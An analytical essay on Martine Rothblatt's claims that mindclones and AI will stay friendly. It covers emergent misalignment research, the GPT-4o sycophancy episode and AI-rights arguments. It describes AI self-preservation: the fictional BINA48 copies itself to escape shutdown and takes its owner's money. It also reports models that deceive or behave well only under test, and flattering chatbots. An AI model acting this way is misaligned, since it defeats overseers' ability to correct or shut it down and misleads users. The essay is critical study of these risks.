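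Rothblatt expects software minds to change quickly. In the post on survival, she explains that a software mind can pass on everything it has acquired, whereas a biological child does not inherit what its parents learned. Software minds can therefore evolve without waiting for lucky mutations. She offers this as a reason to take mindclones seriously now, but it also shortens the time that anyone can rely on them to resemble humans.

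Rothblatt's theory of identity makes her safety argument harder to defend, because it allows the kind of change that the argument needs to rule out. If somebody can remain the same person through decades of change, Ana's mindclone could change its mind about nearly everything and still be Ana. A mindclone that thought a hundred times faster than Ana could live through a century of experience in one year of her life, and few people would promise to keep their present opinions for that long.

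Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think much depends on computer security, since emulations are more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. On this view, copying people could be dangerous even if the people copied are decent.

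Mindclones might also be more powerful than humans, and most evidence that people behave well comes from people who need one another and can punish one another. Rothblatt replies that mindclones would have nothing to gain from eliminating humans, who would account for a vanishing share of their wealth and production, partly because solar power would make energy virtually free by 2030. She adds that what is good for humans would be "pretty much irrelevant to mindclones". She means this as reassurance, and it does remove one motive for attack. But mindclones could harm humans without hostility, just as officials can flood a valley for a reservoir without wishing the villagers harm. If human welfare is irrelevant to the more powerful party, humans depend on its kindness, and the argument was supposed to establish whether that kindness would survive.

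### Must an intelligent mind be human?

At a public debate in 2016, an audience member asked Rothblatt what would happen when a computer became smarter than humans and could replicate itself. According to the transcript of Intelligence Squared U.S.'s *Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, she replied that an AI "needs to be as human as we are" in order to be intelligent, so humans and AI lie on one continuum of consciousness. If that were true, her optimism about mindclones would extend to every advanced AI, including those not copied from a person.

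Rothblatt's claim conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. An agent can be very good at all of these without caring about people, because it can know what would hurt somebody and not mind. Rothblatt could answer that her definition of intelligence includes empathy. That would make her claim true by definition, but it would offer no protection, because an AI that was superb at planning but lacked empathy could still do great harm, even though it wouldn't count as intelligent in her sense.

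Her comparison with flight, which she repeated that evening, also weakens her argument. An aeroplane flies as a bird does but has no instinct to build nests. By the same reasoning, software might do what a human mind does without wanting anything that humans want.

The debate took place while Google's program AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, was beating one of the world's best Go players. The following year, David Silver and colleagues described a successor in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned only by playing against itself, and it beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Removing the human examples made the program stronger in this case, but Go is a narrow skill and the result proves nothing about minds in general.

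James Hughes, a sociologist and Rothblatt's partner in the debate, was much less confident than she was. He said that an artificial intelligence might want only to communicate with whales or the stock market, or might grow like moss on a mountain, and that "we just have no idea what artificial minds are going to be like". Rothblatt began her reply by agreeing with him, then talked about who builds the internet. If Hughes is right, copies of people are only a small part of the range of possible artificial minds, and the good behaviour of a copy would be little evidence of how other kinds would behave.

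The orthogonality thesis is also limited because it covers which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. A company that starts from human material may well end up with a mind somewhat like a human's.

### Language models

Today's language models learn to predict enormous quantities of human writing, and in doing so they pick up what people mean by fairness, cruelty and a broken promise. This counts in Rothblatt's favour. Two of her opponents in 2016 came close to making the same point. Jaron Lanier insisted that translation software depended on the work of millions of translators, and Andrew Keen said that Google's algorithm was really "us". A model trained this way is much less alien than a program that starts with a goal and no knowledge of people.

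But the writing comes from millions of people who disagree, so the model inherits no one person's values. In Rothblatt's terms, it is nearer to a beman than to a mindclone. Developers then train it further, using examples of the answers they want and rewards for good ones. This training can change its behaviour in ways they did not intend.

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user had asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The flawed code was the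 same, so the model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant who would hide the flaws.

That character probably came from people as well. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked inside models that had changed in this way and found a pattern of activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. A model trained on human writing learns from swindlers and tyrants along with everyone else, and it can come to act like any of them. Wang and colleagues reversed the change with a few hundred good examples, which is encouraging, but they already knew that the model needed correcting.

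## Would public choice and fair treatment keep AI friendly?

In addition to her claim that AI will be like its makers, Rothblatt has argued that the public will reject AI that harms people and that artificial minds are unlikely to turn on people who treat them well. Either protection might help even if a copied mind had the wrong values.

### The 2016 debate

She made the first argument in New York on 9 March 2016, when she and James Hughes opposed the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". In the Intelligence Squared U.S. transcript, she says that people run from cars that don't stop and don't buy stoves that explode. She argued that AI would likewise develop in an environment where "humans are the agents of selection", and that hundreds of millions of people would favour friendly AI and "stamp out the unfriendly AI". A sympathetic audience member, writing for IEET,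 compared this to breeding crops and domesticating animals.

Rothblatt expected the public to build AI as well as choose it. She thought there was "nothing to fear" because millions of hackers around the world would create it from open-source software, which anyone may read and change. She conceded, as she had about mindclones, that some AI would be bad, but she expected development to take decades and believed there was time to get it right.

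Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur turned critic of the industry, doubted that the public would have much choice. He called open source "just another ideological dream" and pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple owned the platforms everybody used. He didn't consider them bad companies, but he thought they cared about profit and monopoly. Rothblatt replied that Google would fade as IBM had. She may be right about Google, but if another large company replaces it, users will still choose from what a few companies offer.

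Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft, objected to talk of good and evil machines. If a drone kills the wrong people, he said, it makes no difference whether a clever algorithm erred or the drone malfunctioned, because in both cases people built it badly. He feared that blaming the machine lets its makers escape responsibility, and told the audience, "Don't give up your sense of human responsibility." He also said that people lower themselves to make computers seem smarter, as when teachers teach to a test so that an algorithm will rate them well. This is a problem for Rothblatt's reliance on public choice, because people who adjust to a product are poor judges of whether to keep it.

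Audience support for the motion rose from 30% before the debate to 59% after it, while opposition fell from 41% to 30%, so Rothblatt and Hughes lost. Online viewers voted 87 to 57 against the motion, according to VICE, whose reporter was in the hall and changed sides during the evening. The IEET writer recalled that the motion's negative wording confused people, and suspected that some had voted tactically, since the winner was the side that gained the most support between the two votes.

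The result also says little about misalignment, which neither team was much worried about. Keen called it absurd to think that robots would acquire their own consciousness within five or ten years, and preferred to talk about jobs and ownership. All four debaters agreed that films about murderous cyborgs do the field a disservice, according to Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*

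### When people like the fault

Public choice works well on faults that people notice and dislike, such as failing brakes, because drivers who experience them will buy a different car. It works badly on faults that people cannot see, and it encourages faults they enjoy. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades because their engines ran well on it, and governments had to remove it. The comparison with domesticated animals has the same problem. Buyers find flat faces appealing in dogs, so breeders have produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe.

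Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users' own ratings had helped to cause this. OpenAI had added another reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

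OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April. This quick correction supports Rothblatt's view, especially as OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other information, that weekend. But users had also favoured the faulty behaviour, first in the ratings and then in the trial. The staff who noticed something wrong before the release were specialists, and the company overruled them because the public seemed happy.

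OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Whether that control helps depends on how they use it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

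Some people cannot tell that they are being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot tended to come away surer that they were right and less willing to apologise than those who got a non-flattering one. They also tended to rate its answers more highly and be more willing to use it again. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other one.

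That other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the preference may be a dislike of being scolded. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is more convincing because they included a neutral option. But Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 ordinary models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The 11 included models from Meta, DeepSeek and others that anyone can download and modify. Keen was therefore too dismissive of open development, but open models still flatter users.

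However, people do not reward endless flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how well each version kept to the truth when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. They then had about 400 people each discuss policy or revise emails with one of the versions. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the most flattering version no higher or lower than the ordinary one.

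So users penalised the most reliable model but not the least reliable one. The tasks gave them little reason to notice the difference, though, since the accuracy scores came from a separate test and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

### Harm that users cannot see or undo

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a harm that no user could have noticed alone. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and had the chatbot groups discuss personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the other chatbot users did and felt better after them. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

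The difference is small, and the flattering chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others. But the difference appears only when researchers compare the groups. Ana cannot know how the same three weeks with a neutral chatbot would have affected her, so she has no reason to switch.

A model might also hide a fault. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite experiments in which models protected their goals by deceiving people or by behaving well only during tests. Choosing the models that seem friendliest would not weed out a deceptive one and might even favour it.

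Rothblatt's argument also depends on people surviving their mistakes. If a stove explodes, other people learn not to buy that model, but an AI that took control of its own off switch could prevent them from choosing again. Hughes was on her side in the debate but wanted more protection than the market provides. He thought a catastrophe was unlikely, but proposed preparing for one with resilient computer systems and the ability to turn off parts of the internet.

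Trial and error also takes time, and there may be less time than Rothblatt expected. Salib and Goldstein report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sees a 50% chance of it by 2030. AGI here means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans unaided. Other experts expect it to take longer, perhaps decades.

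### Frankenfolk

In *The Geoethics of Frankenfolk*, a July 2011 lecture, Rothblatt finds the same plot in *Frankenstein*, in the 1920 play that gave us the word "robot" and in many later films. A human makes an imitation person, the imitation feels rejected and runs amok, and the human regrets making it. She sees the same pattern in the history of civil rights, where societies raised the hopes of women and racial minorities, disappointed them and then faced conflict. She advises, "Love what you create and what you create will love you," and says Frankenstein's monster would not have gone berserk if its maker had loved it.

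Rothblatt's evidence is mostly fiction, and she points out that the stories come from people who know how humans react to ill-treatment. The stories are good evidence about humans, and perhaps about a faithful copy of one. Ana's mindclone might well resent being treated as property. But an AI that wanted only paperclips would not value love, and treating it kindly would not change its goal.

Rothblatt attributes the murders by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to resentment at being a second-class citizen, but the film suggests a different explanation. HAL turns on the astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it. A computer with a mission to complete has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it resents its treatment.

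Rothblatt's two arguments are also in tension. In 2011 she warned that rejected creations become dangerous, but in 2016 she wanted people to stamp out unfriendly AI. She could reply that people should reject bad designs early and be kind to any mind that already exists. Her plan for regulators to approve mindware would do roughly that, but people would have to know when a design had become a mind.

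### The computer that sued

Rothblatt had already staged a mock trial about this at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco in September 2003. Lawyers acted out a case in which an intelligent computer sued its owner. *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, an anthropologist's study of transhumanism (Farman, 2019), names her as the organiser. The computer in the trial was called BINA48, years before the robot of that name existed.

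In *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006), the fictional Exabit Corporation has trained BINA48 to answer customer-service calls, empathise with callers and seem human to them. BINA48 learns that the company plans to disconnect it and alter it so that it no longer has the same personality. It emails several lawyers, asks them to save its life and offers to pay them from the $10,000 it has earned moonlighting as an online researcher.

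The Law Gazette reported at the time that BINA48's lawyer claimed rights for any computer clever enough to act on its own initiative. Exabit's lawyer replied that machines merely imitate feelings. Audience members served as jurors and sided with BINA48, deciding that Exabit should not be allowed to turn it off, but the judge overruled them. According to Natale (2007), he doubted that a court could let a computer sue without the legislature's authorization. He also barred the company from switching BINA48 off until an appeal was over, which temporarily granted BINA48's request.

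The sequels make BINA48 look more alarming than Rothblatt seems to have intended. In the 2005 trial, BINA48 has lost its appeals. It learns from internet phone calls that Exabit is about to shut it down, and it copies itself to a second company computer in Florida, displacing the software there. Rothblatt, as its lawyer, presented this as a move to another state, which helped her bring the case in federal court. In the 2007 trial, which Farman attended, BINA48 learns that a new owner plans to get rid of it, and it transfers $10 million of the owner's online game winnings to its own account. The judge declared it a person, and the audience cheered.

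Rothblatt treats BINA48's behaviour as a claim to life. A safety researcher would see a system that had found out about its shutdown, copied itself to escape and taken money to prevent another attempt. Both could be right, since a conscious being can have a claim to life and still be dangerous. But the behaviour doesn't show whether BINA48 is conscious. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has a strong reason to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. That reason doesn't depend on the AI having feelings. BINA48's moving email is also weak evidence of consciousness, because Exabit had trained it to seem human.

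A win for BINA48 would also have made mistakes like the GPT-4o update harder to correct. OpenAI fixed that update by replacing the model with a version that had a different personality, which is what BINA48 went to court to prevent. Nobody needed GPT-4o's permission for this, but if courts had recognised it as a person, the public could have had to keep it running even after rejecting it.

### Would rights make AI safer?

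Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that giving AI some rights would protect humans, whether or not AI is conscious. They start from current law, which treats an AI as its company's property. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to replace it and the AI will want to prevent that, so each has a reason to attack first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

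Some invented numbers show how it works. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

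The right not to be switched off, which BINA48 wanted, would not solve this. If that right lowered the value of peace to humans from 3 to 2 and raised it for the AI from 3 to 4, humans would have more to gain from attacking than before. Salib and Goldstein add that humans could not credibly promise to respect such a right as AI became more capable.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Humans might then offer computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a cancer. If future trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 5 to each and a surprise attack only 4, so neither side gains by attacking if the other stays peaceful. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, because it would get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade therefore makes peace possible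 but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea".

Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only while humans have something to sell. They think this could remain true for a long time, because even an AI better than people at everything might gain by leaving some work to them. But Rothblatt found it reassuring that humans would account for a vanishing share of mindclones' wealth. If Salib and Goldstein are right, that is a reason to worry, because the less humans have to trade, the less an AI loses by attacking them.

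Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, thinks rights would make AI more dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AIs are not conscious, and that controlling one that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". He mainly criticizes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its model Claude. It tells Claude that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman thinks this amounts to training an AI to expect freedoms and protections. He has since said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 2026).

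His concern is plausible, given that training GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its answers to unrelated questions. But he is mostly worried about what developers teach a model about itself, whereas Salib and Goldstein are concerned with what the law lets it do. A government could let an AI own property, as corporations do, without anyone telling the AI that it might be conscious.

They differ more deeply over why an AI would resist control. If it resists because it believes it has rights, developers can avoid the problem by not teaching that belief, but leaving out any mention of welfare won't help if it resists simply because it has goals. The experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite support the second explanation, at least in part. Those experiments date from December 2024 and January 2025, a year before Anthropic published its constitution, so the constitution cannot have caused the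 resistance they found. It could still make resistance more common. Developers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on passages about its welfare, and comparing how each responds when people try to correct it.
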